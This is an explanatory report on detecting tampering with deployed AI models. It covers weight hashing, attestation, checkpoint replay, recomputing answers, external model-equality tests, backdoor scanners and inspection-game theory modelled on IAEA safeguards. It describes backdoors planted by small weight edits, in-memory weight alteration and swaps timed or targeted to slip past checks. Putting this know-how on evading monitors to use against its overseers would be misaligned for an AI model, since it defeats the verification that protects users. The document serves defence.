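The release system checks a signature to confirm that the approved file is going into service. The machines that answer users may then run for weeks, during which someone could change the stored file, the copy in memory or the software around it. The company therefore has to keep comparing what is running with what it approved.

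### Hashes and signatures

The weights of a large model usually fill many files. The company hashes each one with a function such as SHA-256, which outputs a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The company lists these hashes in a manifest, along with hashes of the system prompt and the serving software, and signs the manifest.

When someone later hashes the files again, a match shows only that each file is identical to the one whose hash is on the list. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a match is no more trustworthy than the evidence that the listed hash is genuine.

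A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the list and that nobody has changed it since. But as Zeng, Severi and colleagues observed in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a signature doesn't establish that a model is safe, and weights that an insider altered before signing will pass every later check.

Companies often compress a model before putting it into service, which changes nearly all of its weights. The signature on the original weights doesn't cover the compressed copy, so the company has to sign that too. Whoever runs the conversion could alter the model before that second signature. If the conversion gives the same result every time, a second team can repeat it from the signed original and check that the hashes match.

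Google (2025) wants developers to sign models at every stage from training to use, because users can't judge weights by inspecting them. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies that run downloaded models to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, and to record any unsigned model as an open risk.

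### Attestation from start-up to loaded model

A hash check has to run on some machine. If an attacker controls that machine, his software can send back the expected hash while using other weights. Attestation relies instead on the hardware, which is much harder to alter. It works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor and certifies the matching public key.
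2. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it is about to run.
3. The company's verification server sends a random number that it has never used before. The processor signs this number together with the hashes, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The server checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer and that the hashes are on the approved list.
5. The GPU, the chip that does most of the model's calculations, supplies a signed report of its own.

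In the NVIDIA systems tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for its protected mode only after the whole chain of reports passes.

These reports don't cover the weights. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the processor's report contains measurements of the start-up software, and the GPU's report shows that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA one running in confidential mode. The machine loads the weights later, so the approved software has to measure them. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a design in which the software hashes the weights once at start-up, then signs the hash together with a fresh number, using a key that the hardware has already attested.

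For the data that the model processes, the same design hashes the copy already in protected memory, so no one can substitute another copy between the check and its use. A company should likewise hash the copy of the weights that the model will run from, rather than the file on disk.

Customers can use attestation too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. A customer can check a machine against that policy without seeing the weights.

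Approved software that contains a flaw will still pass attestation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also says that protected hardware was designed to resist attackers who control the machine's software, including its operating system. It was not designed to stop people with physical access to the machine, so a customer still has to trust the data centre's operator. The slowdown is a weaker objection, since the survey puts it below 7% for a small model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion.

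| Check that passes | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the stored file | The file is identical to the one on the list | The list is false, or memory holds something else |
| Signature on the list | A holder of the key signed it, and it has not changed since | Someone altered the weights before signing, or stole the key |
| Attestation at start-up | Genuine hardware started the approved software | The software has a flaw, or someone changed it in memory later |
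| Signed hash of the weights as loaded | The approved software loaded the approved weights | Someone changed the weights in memory later |

### Why training is harder to check

Weights in service should never change, so any difference from the approved hash is a warning. During training, the weights change at every step and nobody knows the next values in advance, so there is no approved hash to compare them with.

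Developers save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, at intervals during training. A company can sign each checkpoint when saving it and check the signature when training resumes from it. This exposes any change made to the checkpoint in storage, but not interference with training between checkpoints.

To check that interval, the company's engineers can load the earlier checkpoint, run the same code on the same data in the same order, and see whether they get the later checkpoint. If they do, the recorded code and data produced those weights. The data may still be bad, since poisoned documents would produce the same weights both times.

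Repeating a computation exactly is difficult. GPUs add up long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition affects the rounding, so two runs can give different results even if nobody has tampered with either. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows the computation. If they instead accept results that are close but not identical, a careful attacker could hide a small change within the tolerance.

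Repeating randomly chosen parts of a training run is much better at catching sustained interference than a single change. Suppose a company saves 1,000 checkpoints and repeats ten of the intervals between them, which adds 1% to its computing bill. If an attacker interfered in 100 intervals, the chance of repeating at least one of them is about 65%. If he interfered in only one, the chance is 1%. Repeating later intervals doesn't reveal the change, because they start from the altered checkpoint and produce the same results as before.

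### How long a swap lasts

Once a model is in service, the chance of catching a swap of its weights depends on how long the swap lasts. Suppose a company hashes the weights on each machine at random times, on average once an hour. The times are random because someone who knew a fixed schedule could fit a short swap between two checks. The chance of no check in *t* hours is e^(−*t*), so a swap lasting *t* hours is caught with probability 1 − e^(−*t*).

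| Length of the swap | Chance that a check catches it |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 39% |
| 1 hour | 63% |
| 3 hours | 95% |
| 6 hours | 99.8% |

In the earlier worked example, a 28% chance of early detection deterred the insider, but it took about 90% to deter the state. Hourly checks give a 28% chance of early detection for a swap that must last 20 minutes, and a 90% chance for one that must last about two and a quarter hours. If the company acts as soon as a check fails, hourly checks would deter both attackers from any plan that needs the altered model for an afternoon, but would not deter either from a five-minute swap.

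More frequent checks catch more swaps, but the time each check takes limits how often the company can run them. To catch 90% of five-minute swaps, it would have to check about every two minutes. Hashing a terabyte of weights at two gigabytes a second takes more than eight minutes.

A company also has to check each machine at that rate. If it has 1,000 machines and checks one of them an hour, it has only a 0.6% chance of catching a six-hour swap on a single machine. An attacker who wants to alter every user's answers has to change all the machines, which brings the chance back to 99.8%, but one who targets a single user may need to change only the machine that serves that user.

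Logging every load of weights closes most of this gap. To run different weights, a machine normally has to load them, and an attacker who wants to hide the swap has to reload the approved ones afterwards. If the software hashes the weights at each load and sends the result to a tamper-evident log, even a five-minute swap leaves an entry with the wrong hash. A load that no release or fault explains is suspicious even when the hash is right, and someone should find out why it happened.

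Altered weights can stay in memory for weeks after someone has put the approved file back on disk. The log also covers this case, which checks of the stored file miss. If the software refuses to serve weights with the wrong hash, the check blocks altered weights as well as detecting them. A company could also publish parts of the log to make later edits to it easier to notice.

### Small edits that tests miss

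Banerjee and Aarne judged direct edits to the weights easy to notice, but they were considering crude edits, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise. Zeroed weights are obvious in the file, and noise sharply raises a model's error rate.

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft showed that a very small change to a finished model's weights can plant a backdoor that ordinary tests miss. One edited model scored close to the original on tests of mathematics and command-line work. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

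Anyone with the original weights can easily detect such an edit, because the hash no longer matches. Comparing the two sets of weights number by number then shows where they differ. This comparison is also useful after legitimate retraining, which changes the hash too, because retraining usually shifts many weights slightly, whereas the edits Microsoft studied changed a few weights a lot. Microsoft advises companies to compare every model with its declared original before deployment and after each update.

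So Banerjee and Aarne were right that a company can detect tampering if it has the original weights and checks against them. The hashes and signed checkpoints they proposed against swaps would also catch small edits. But a company can no longer assume that tampering with the weights will show up in its test results.

Tampering is much harder to detect reliably without the original weights. Zeng and colleagues built a detector for this case, and also asked two leading AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to inspect each set of weights for up to two hours.

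| Method | Altered models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built detector | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |

The detector was tested on only 35 altered and 31 clean models. It raised three false alarms on the clean models, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 3% to 25%. The AI auditors inspected 114 altered and 103 clean models. Opus 5.5 wrongly declared 41% of the altered ones clean. GPT-6 Astra never made that mistake, but it never declared any model clean, and it gave no verdict on almost all of the clean ones.

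Even a 10% false alarm rate is a serious problem when tampering is rare. If a company scanned 1,000 models and one had been altered, it could expect about 97 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Tanveer, also at Microsoft, had a similar problem with a different scanner, which labelled four of five altered files as backdoored but rated the fifth and all 17 clean files "suspicious", so nobody could use it to approve a model.

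In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, said that Microsoft's announcement recommended AI auditors without giving operational detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. The paper's test results partly address this complaint, but they aren't operational rates and don't show what it would cost to audit every model a large company runs.

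Kirkwood also objected that a scanner that catches experimental edits may not catch an attacker who designs around it. Zeng and colleagues concede that they tested their detector only on the kind of edit they had studied. An earlier Microsoft project, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), is open to the same objection. The Hacker News (2026) explains that one sign it relies on is the tendency of backdoored models to leak the data used to poison them. This sign helps only if the attacker used such data.

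A company that trained its own model should therefore keep the original and compare the running weights against it. The model is still worth scanning before signing it, since an insider may already have altered the copy that everyone will later treat as the original.

### Changes made in memory

Weights can also be altered while a model is running. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, researchers at the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated this in October 2026 by using a server's own hardware to change a model's weights in memory. In one test, they greatly raised a model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, the altered system told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

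The stored file doesn't change in such a case, so its hash still matches. The log shows nothing unusual, because no machine has loaded any weights. To detect the tampering, a company would have to hash the weights in memory, or rerun some of the model's answers on a trusted copy. Hashing in memory takes some preparation. Serving software may split and rearrange the weights across several GPUs, and the company then needs a recorded hash for each piece.

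The attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches either a data processing unit (a chip that helps run the data centre) or the controller that administrators use to manage a server remotely. Certain security settings also have to be off. NVIDIA, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that it had found nothing in these "hypothetical scenarios" that the industry didn't already know, and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says their effect depends on how companies configure and use them.

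Two independent experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attack was fundamentally the same as others that exploit direct access to memory. His comment supports both Eclypsium's results and NVIDIA's point that the problem is old. Neither company has said what share of AI servers run with the relevant protections off, so nobody can say how exposed the industry is.

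NVIDIA promotes its data processing units for security monitoring. They run separately from the rest of the server, so monitoring continues even if an attacker takes over the main system. Eclypsium considered a different case, in which the attacker had reached the data processing unit itself. A company that relies on these units for monitoring therefore has to protect and check them at least as carefully as the servers they monitor.

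Earlier research had shown that weights in memory are vulnerable. In 2025, researchers found that changing a single bit in a GPU's memory could drastically reduce a model's accuracy, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. Ordinary performance tests would probably expose that kind of sabotage, but they would be less likely to expose a change that affected only answers about one topic, such as Taiwan.

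### A checklist

RAND's guide to security controls recommends verifying weights regularly with hashes and signatures, keeping secure backups, and maintaining a central inventory of models in production. The inventory matters because nobody can check a machine they don't know is running a model. The table below lists the other checks from this section.

| What to measure | When | Where to keep the reference | If the check fails |
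|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the manifest | Every release | Public key on the verification server | Block the release |
| Weights compared number by number | Every update | Offline copy of the original weights | Hold the update until someone explains the difference |
| Hash of the weights and system prompt as loaded | Every load | Signed manifest on the verification server | Keep the machine out of service |
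| Attestation reports | Every start, then at random | Approved list, beside the manifest | Send the machine no requests |
| Memory protection settings | Every start and after repairs | Approved settings, beside the manifest | Take the machine out of service |
| Hash of the weights in memory | At random | Signed manifest | Take the machine out of service |
| Scan without an original | Before signing | None available | Investigate before signing |
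| Missing or late results | All the time | Inventory of machines | Treat as a failed check |

People who can change the weights in service should not be able to change the references those weights are checked against. An administrator who controls both could alter the model and then change the references to match.

A wrong hash on one machine may have an innocent cause, such as faulty memory. The company can take that machine out of service at once, and users will hardly notice. If several machines return the same wrong hash, faulty memory is very unlikely to be the cause, because random errors would give each machine a different hash. Someone has either released a version without recording it or swapped the weights. The company should then stop the service, or return to an earlier approved version, until it knows which happened.

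## Checking the answers of a model in service

The Eclypsium researchers changed weights in memory, which checking the stored file can't reveal. But a tamperer usually wants to change a model's answers, and a company can check those by recomputing some of them on a trusted machine with the approved weights. Customers and outside auditors, who have no access to the company's machines, can compare the answers they receive with a reference set.

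### Recomputing an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token a score. The serving software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The software generates the noise from a number called a seed, so a second machine with the same seed can reproduce the noise.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, used this to check answers. A trusted machine takes the prompt, the answer and the seed, and works out which token the approved model would have picked at each position, given the tokens before it. It then calculates

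gap = total for the token it would have picked − total for the token in the answer.

If both machines picked the same token, the gap is zero. If the trusted machine's token has a total of 12.1 and the answer's token has 12.0, rounding could explain the gap. If the answer's token has only 4.0, it probably came from different weights, instructions or software.

Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it, because the trusted machine already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that checking is three to five times faster. Recomputing one answer in 1,000 should therefore add less than 0.1% to a company's computing bill. The company has to keep the sampled prompts until it has checked the answers, which some customers may not allow.

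The trusted machine should use its own copy of the approved system prompt. If it used the prompt that the serving machine recorded, it would reproduce the effects of any tampering with that prompt and find nothing wrong. Search results and fetched documents have to come from the serving machine's record, so recomputation can't show whether someone altered them.

A company can also compare the calculation behind an answer. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the serving machine records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, and the trusted machine recomputes them. Each record is 258 bytes, so 10 million answers a day of 300 tokens each would produce about 24 gigabytes of records, which is very little for a company of that size. Comparing these records is a more sensitive check than comparing the words alone, but Karvonen and colleagues point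 out that it doesn't prove the model chose those words. They recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

The team that trained the model INTELLECT-2 used TOPLOC to check work done on computers it had no reason to trust. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), checking was up to 100 times faster than generating. The team rewarded contributors for valid work and penalized them for invalid work. Contributors couldn't tell which pieces the team would check, so they had a reason to do all of them honestly.

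### How much difference to allow

Recomputed answers, like repeated training runs, rarely match the originals exactly, because rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. For a model in service, that order can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling, as well as on the GPU type and software version.

These differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with no random noise, and gave 80 different answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to commercial services running two small open models, and the answers never exactly matched those from a local copy.

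A company that regenerated each answer and compared the two texts would therefore get constant false alarms. The DiFR check avoids most of them because the trusted machine generates each token from the preceding tokens in the answer the user received. Over 98% of tokens then match.

To set the tolerance for the rest, the company runs the approved model on every combination of hardware and software it allows and measures how much the results differ. It then does the same with deliberately altered versions of the model and sets the tolerance between the two sets of differences. Ong and colleagues counted how many of the 128 recorded values differed in rough size (the nearest power of two below each value).

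| Comparison | Values that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, different honest set-ups | At most 28 |
| Threshold | 38 |
| Same model with an added instruction | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

The added instructions told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement, to avoid discussing homelessness and poverty, or to praise tacos. The method made no mistakes in these tests. Ong and colleagues expect small edits to a prompt or slight retraining to be much harder to detect.

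Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each configuration. After 300 tokens, about one answer, they could almost perfectly identify a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits, with at most 1% false alarms. They needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect compression of the model's working memory alone. A slightly altered model picks the same token as the original more than 95% of the time, so evidence builds up slowly. In such cases, the check can show that something is wrong with a batch of answers, but not which answers are affected.

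A wide tolerance also makes small changes harder to find. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two types of GPU as honest, their standard score could no longer reliably detect a small change in the largest model's noise setting, but it could when the trusted machine matched the serving machine. They also found that one popular software library produced differences about as large as one of their deliberate faults, and they left it out of the honest set. A company also has to decide which differences to accept, and it can accept fewer if it checks answers on the same kind of machine that produced them.

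It may be possible to check answers without a tolerance. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced a model's calculations exactly across several types of NVIDIA GPU by emulating one type on another. The serving machine must record how it ran each calculation in enough detail for it to be repeated, and must avoid certain operations whose order varies. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted a way of making their output deterministic. If exact recomputation works at scale, a company could treat any difference as an alarm.

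### One answer in a thousand

Suppose a company serves 10 million answers a day and recomputes one in 1,000, chosen at random. Suppose also, optimistically, that the check recognises every altered answer it examines. If someone alters *n* answers, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

| Altered answers | Chance of noticing |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 700 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

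A swap that affects every user produces 3,000 altered answers in about 26 seconds. Sampling is much better than hourly hash checks at catching such a swap when it is short, since hourly checks catch only 8% of five-minute swaps. But if an attacker changes only the 20 answers that one finance ministry official receives, sampling will probably miss all of them. Raising the sampling rate to one in 100 answers would increase the chance of catching at least one to only 18%.

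False alarms limit how much the company can check. At this rate it makes 10,000 checks a day, so if 0.1% of honest answers fail, staff have ten false alarms a day to investigate, which takes five hours if each needs half an hour. Karvonen and colleagues allowed a 1% false-alarm rate in their tests, which would mean 100 false alarms a day here.

Staff can't rely on the number of alarms to detect an attack. If an attacker alters 3,000 answers in a day, the company can expect three genuine alarms on top of the usual ten false ones. Chance alone would produce 13 or more false alarms on about one day in five. Someone has to investigate each alarm, and people who have investigated hundreds of false ones may stop looking carefully.

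A second trusted machine could recompute each flagged answer before anyone investigates. If errors on the two machines were unrelated, only one honest answer in a million would fail both checks, or about one every 100 days. But the errors may be related, because some prompts could cause unusually large rounding errors on any machine.

Some of the remaining alarms will come from faults the company wants to know about anyway. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. They simulated bugs that affected 1% of tokens, and their method found most of them, although in the largest model, finding the mildest bug required combining the scores differently.

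### Comparing answers from outside

Outsiders usually don't know the seed, so they can't check each token this way. They can still check whether a service's answers, taken together, look like those of the model it claims to run. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this.

Researchers sent 25 prompts to a service and to a reference copy of the model, and collected about ten answers to each prompt from both. They then counted how often two answers had the same token in the same position. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources should resemble each other about as much as answers from the same source do. The auditor can estimate how large a difference chance could produce by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and repeating the count.

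In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that had been compressed or made to watermark their text. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services running four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. Each audit cost less than $1.

A failed test doesn't prove dishonesty, because a service may use different settings or have a bug. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examined this problem using another method, which flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small change in the noise setting only 8% of the time. But the method also flagged 61% of changes to how long the same model reasoned before answering.

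These tests become much weaker when only some of the answers are altered. Cai and colleagues found that when a compressed model supplied a fifth of the answers, the 2024 test did no better than chance. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a test for partial substitution. It measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusts for settings that affect all the answers, and counts the answers that are still very surprising.

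An audit takes 200 requests and two to eight minutes on one GPU, and costs less than $0.16 in fees. On 26 services believed to be honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The detection rates below are for a service that claims to run Qwen3.8-27B but sometimes uses another model. They come from simulated audits that mixed real answers from the substitute with locally generated answers from the claimed model.

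| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Previous Qwen version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous Qwen version, from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows involve the same substitute model, so an auditor can't assume that a good result on one platform will carry over to another.

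These studies mainly concern companies that save money by using a cheaper model, which tends to differ from the real one in all its answers. A tamperer who starts from the approved weights may change only answers about Taiwan, and an auditor who doesn't ask about Taiwan is unlikely to notice. But retraining can also affect unrelated answers. Gao and colleagues retrained a small Llama model on computer code, and their test usually detected the change from how the model continued Wikipedia articles. The small edits that Microsoft studied, which barely affected ordinary test scores, would probably be harder to find this way.

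Auditors also have to make their requests look like ordinary use. Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider may treat an audit differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that its test has not been tried against an adversary who knows how the test works.

Even crude substitution can last when users don't check. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and found that 187 research papers had used these resellers. Of the 24 models they tested from three resellers, 11 failed an identity test and another three differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google and 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues consider the failed identity tests consistent with substitution,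 but not proof of which model ran or what the reseller intended.

### When outsiders don't have the weights

Most of these tests need a copy of the approved model, which customers of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't have. They can instead compare a service's current answers with its past ones. Some services also return the probability of each token, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that these probabilities can reveal even a single step of retraining. But a legitimate update changes them too, and the comparison won't reveal tampering from before the customer's first measurement.

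The company could in principle give customers a mathematical proof that it used particular weights without revealing them, but producing the proof is still very slow. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that the most efficient complete system it identified takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a calculation as an ordinary server takes to process the prompt. That system also proves a simplified version of the model, not the one that actually runs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a random sample of the calculation, but one test still took about 13.9 hours for a single inference.

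*IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the computation needed for proofs by having an auditor send requests that look like any other user's, then demand proof for only those requests. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes another option, which lets customers recompute parts of the work inside protected hardware. They would have to trust that hardware, as they do with attestation, but wouldn't have to rely on the company's claim about the result.

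### Backdoors in the approved weights

Recomputation, like a hash check, misses a backdoor in the approved weights because the trusted copy contains it too, so comparing the two shows no difference. An outsider whose reference copy contains the backdoor has the same problem. Audits of a model's behaviour miss some planted behaviour, so researchers have also looked for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model.

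The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 uses three such traces. First, when the trigger appears in a prompt, the model's attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the other words, and the output becomes much more predictable. Second, the scanner looks for the leaked poisoning data mentioned earlier, which sometimes includes the trigger. Third, part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

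The scanner first gets the model to produce text it has memorised, then picks out suspicious fragments and scores them for these signs. Staff receive a ranked list of possible triggers to test. The scanner needs no further training and no prior knowledge of what the backdoor does.

Microsoft tested the detection method on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The method also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code, where the harmful output varies.

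Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss other kinds. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's service. Microsoft has not tried it on models that also handle images or sound, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

The leaked fragments may also be rare. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one had any connection with the backdoor. Other methods don't depend on such leaks. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a search of the weights ranked one of the four pieces of a trigger phrase first among 49,152 candidates. The search didn't require knowing the phrase or whether there was a backdoor. After finding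 one piece, an auditor could try likely completions of the phrase.

A company can also monitor for backdoors while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes detectors that use a model's internal values to recognise when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. In controlled experiments, they did this almost perfectly without being given the trigger. They may work less well on a different family of models, or against an attacker who trained the backdoor to evade them.

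## Deciding how often to inspect and what to announce

Scanning a model for backdoors or reviewing a month of changes takes skilled staff time, so a company can't do it constantly. It has to decide how often to inspect, and insiders will respond to its decision. The earlier thresholds for a single attacker are based on a fixed chance of detection. In practice that chance can change, because the company also responds to insiders and may be tempted to inspect less after two years without finding tampering.

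### The inspection game

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. Each month, an insider decides whether to tamper and the company decides whether to inspect, and neither knows what the other has chosen. An inspection costs the company c and always finds tampering early enough to avert the whole loss. If the company doesn't inspect, tampering costs it L. An insider who tampers gains B if the company doesn't inspect and suffers an expected penalty of P if it catches him.

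Suppose B = 100, c = 1, L = 1,000 and P = 240, the insider's expected sanction from the earlier example.

| | Insider tampers | Insider does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Company inspects | Company −1, insider −240 | Company −1, insider 0 |
| Company doesn't inspect | Company −1,000, insider +100 | Company 0, insider 0 |

If the company always inspects, the insider doesn't tamper, and the inspections look like a waste of money. If the company then stops inspecting, the insider tampers, and the company has to start again. The only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, is one in which both act unpredictably.

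If the company inspects with probability p, tampering earns the insider (1 − p)B − pP on average, and doing nothing earns him zero. The two are equal when

p = B / (B + P) = 100 / 340, or about 29%.

If the insider tampers with probability t, inspecting costs the company c, and not inspecting costs it tL on average. These are equal when

t = c / L = 1 / 1,000, or 0.1%.

Nobody has to roll dice for this to happen. The 0.1% could also describe a large workforce in which one person in 1,000 tampers.

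If the penalty P doubles to 480, the inspection rate falls to 100 / 580, or about 17%, but the tampering rate stays at 0.1%, because P doesn't appear in its formula. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, proved this result for speeding drivers and the police. A heavier fine reduces speeding at first, but the police then have less reason to patrol, and drivers gradually go back to speeding as often as before.

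Tsebelis thought that the chance of meeting a police patrol depends on how people drive, and that theories of deterrence such as Becker's wrongly treated it like the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on what people do. In his model, rewarding good behaviour or punishing bad behaviour more harshly eventually reduces enforcement but doesn't change the rate of offending. The model implies that a company that settled its employees' grievances would eventually inspect them less, and the same number would tamper.

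Halving the inspection cost c halves the tampering rate, because the company then finds it worthwhile to inspect even when tampering is rarer. If inspections come so late that they avert only half the loss, the tampering rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

All this depends on the company inspecting less often when tampering becomes rare. A security team that has found nothing for years may well lose staff, but an automated check keeps running at its set rate. In an exchange between Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), William Bianco also objected that Tsebelis should have modelled repeated encounters instead of a single one. Repeated encounters are more realistic for a company, whose employees have years to learn how often it inspects.

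### Committing to a rate in advance

A company can avoid Tsebelis's result by announcing its inspection rate first and committing to it. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call this inspector leadership in *Inspection games* (2002). At a rate of 30%, just above the threshold, the insider's expected payoff from tampering is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 240 = −2. If he is rational and believes the announcement, he won't tamper at all.

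The company also saves money. In the original equilibrium it loses an average of 1 a month whether or not it inspects, but with a binding inspection rate of 30% it pays only 0.3. Heavier penalties also become useful, since doubling P lets the company deter the same insider by inspecting about 18% of the time.

Keeping to the announced inspection rate is hard because, once the insider has given up, each inspection costs money and finds nothing. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) imagines an inspector who uses a "roulette wheel" with odds that others can verify. A company could have its verification server start inspections at random and record them in a tamper-evident log. An outside auditor could then confirm the rate from the log, so a busy manager couldn't quietly skip a few inspections.

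A fixed number of inspections is a poor way to keep the promise. In von Stengel's model, the inspected party can count the visits, so he complies while any remain and then breaks the rules whenever he wants. For a company that can afford one audit in two half-years, the model gives a 23% chance of holding it in the first half, which would let an insider tamper safely in the second. If the company instead decided at random each half-year, with a 30% chance of an audit, it would deter him in both halves and hold only 0.6 audits on average. It would have to budget for two, though, because there is a 9% chance of an audit in both halves.

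The company also has to guess how far above the threshold to go. If tampering is worth 150 to the insider instead of 100, the threshold is 38%, and announcing a 30% inspection rate won't deter him. Let r be the chance, in any month, that someone is ready to tamper despite the announced rate. Inspecting at rate p then costs pc + r(1 − p)L on average. Inspecting every time costs c, which is cheaper whenever r is greater than c / L.

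In the example, c / L is 0.1%, and few companies could trust their staff enough to put r below that. Cheap automated checks, such as hashing the weights at every load, should therefore always run. Random inspection makes more sense for expensive checks. If a manual review costs 200, the company can leave some months unreviewed as long as r is below 20%.

For a state, the expected penalty in the earlier example is only 6, so the required inspection rate is 100 / 106, or about 94%. Skipping the remaining inspections would therefore gain little.

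False alarms raise the threshold because honest people risk punishment too. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extended inspector leadership to inspections that can produce false alarms. In this example, if half of all inspections of an honest employee wrongly led to the full penalty, the company would have to inspect 45% of the time instead of 29%. A 5% error rate would raise the threshold by only about one percentage point.

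### How nuclear inspectors set their targets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has run a system of this kind for decades. Its inspectors verify that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary says that inspection deters states "through the risk of early detection". The agency can't physically stop a state from moving its own plutonium, so it depends on detecting the diversion in time for other governments to act.

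To plan inspections, the agency needs to know how much missing material matters. It defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

The time limit is based on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

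The agency then sets a target probability of detecting a diversion. According to the glossary's 2001 edition, the IAEA used 90% as its "high" level and 20% as its "low" level when planning how many items to sample. It usually kept the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, to limit how many discrepancies staff had to investigate. The 2022 edition describes performance targets tailored to each state, based on an analysis of the ways that state could obtain enough material.

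| Target | IAEA's version | Version for a model in service |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 8 kg of plutonium | Smallest number of altered answers that would do serious harm |
| Time limit | One month, three months or one year, depending on the material (2001) | Time from the alteration to that harm |
| Detection probability | 90% or 20% (2001) | Chance of catching a change of that size within the time limit |
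| False alarms | 5% or less (2001) | Share of honest answers or machines that fail a check |

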